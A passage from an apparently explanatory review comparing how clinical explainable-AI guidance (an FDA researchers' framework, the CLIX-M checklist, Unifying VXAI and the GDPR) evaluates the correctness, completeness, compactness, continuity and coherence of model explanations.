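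The order of the tests is a bigger problem. The framework evaluates consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involves clinicians only if an explanation passes all three. This saves clinicians' time, but an explanation that reveals a flaw in the model may fail on plausibility before anyone tests its fidelity. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that relies on patient information printed in the background of a scan. A truthful heatmap would highlight that text and so match the tumour badly. They recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with testing fidelity only in explanations that pass on plausibility. Testing fidelity first, as Jin and colleagues advise, would avoid this problem without taking more of clinicians' time, since both tests can use existing data.

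### A checklist for clinical software

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, address decision-support software more broadly, including models that use patient records. Their 14-item checklist draws on a qualitative study and earlier research. The first item covers why the developers provide explanations. Clinicians then rate each explanation on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability (whether they can act on the information). For example, a long hospital stay signals a higher risk of deterioration, but a doctor can't act on it.

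The checklist recommends that dashboards display only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others as optional context. This makes explanations more compact but less complete. If a model relies heavily on length of stay, the doctor may not see that. Developers are more likely to notice, because the checklist also recommends that they look for bias when features such as length of stay, age or race have unusually high importance.

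The word "correctness" in a completed checklist can be misread, because Brankovic and colleagues define it as the share of explanations that match a ground truth. For images, they suggest measures of overlap and hit rate. If the ground truth is a radiologist's outline, matching it measures coherence. None of the 14 items explicitly requires a deletion or weight-randomisation test, so a developer could complete the checklist without testing whether the explanations describe the model.

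The item on confidence recommends resampling the data or retraining the model with different random seeds, then reporting how much the ranking of features varies. Retraining with different seeds measures consistency across training runs.

The checklist uses "robustness" in yet another sense, to mean combining several explanation methods by weighting or majority vote. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* similarly recommends applying several methods and prioritising the features that all of them highlight. This can filter out the peculiarities of a single method, but the majority can be wrong. For example, three methods that use a black baseline could outvote a fourth that correctly highlights the dark band of air around a collapsed lung.

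Brankovic and colleagues call their checklist provisional and intend it as a starting point for a wider consensus among experts.

### How the guidance covers the five criteria

Developers who want to measure something these two documents leave out can consult *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. It covers many types of explanation but includes only measures that don't require experiments with people. It organises the groups partly by seven desired properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The table matches these properties to the five criteria by name.

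| Criterion | FDA researchers' framework | CLIX-M | *Unifying VXAI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fidelity | No explicit test | Fidelity |
| Completeness | None | None | Coverage is the closest |
| Compactness | None | No separate item | Parsimony |
| Continuity | Consistency | No separate item | Continuity |
| Coherence | Plausibility | Relevance, coherence and "correctness" | Plausibility |

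Neither set of medical guidance lists completeness or compactness as a separate requirement. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* also leaves them out of its own recommendations, which cover faithfulness, plausibility, stability under altered inputs and clinical utility. Omitting compactness is partly defensible, since a study of usefulness should reveal whether an explanation overwhelms clinicians. Completeness is harder for clinicians to judge, because nobody can tell from a heatmap whether the network also used something the map does not show.

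### What the rules ask for

The FDA researchers' framework is not a legal requirement. *Evaluating Explainability* carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy, so a company can't treat a completed scorecard as proof that its device meets FDA rules.

In Europe, researchers often cite the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Its requirement to provide "information about the logic involved" mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement. Most AI models in healthcare assist a person, as *Evaluating Explainability* notes, so *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* goes too far in arguing that black-box models do not satisfy it. The requirement also includes no measure of correctness, completeness or continuity. A developer could attach a Grad-CAM heatmap to every prediction as information about the model's logic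 without testing whether the heatmap describes the model.
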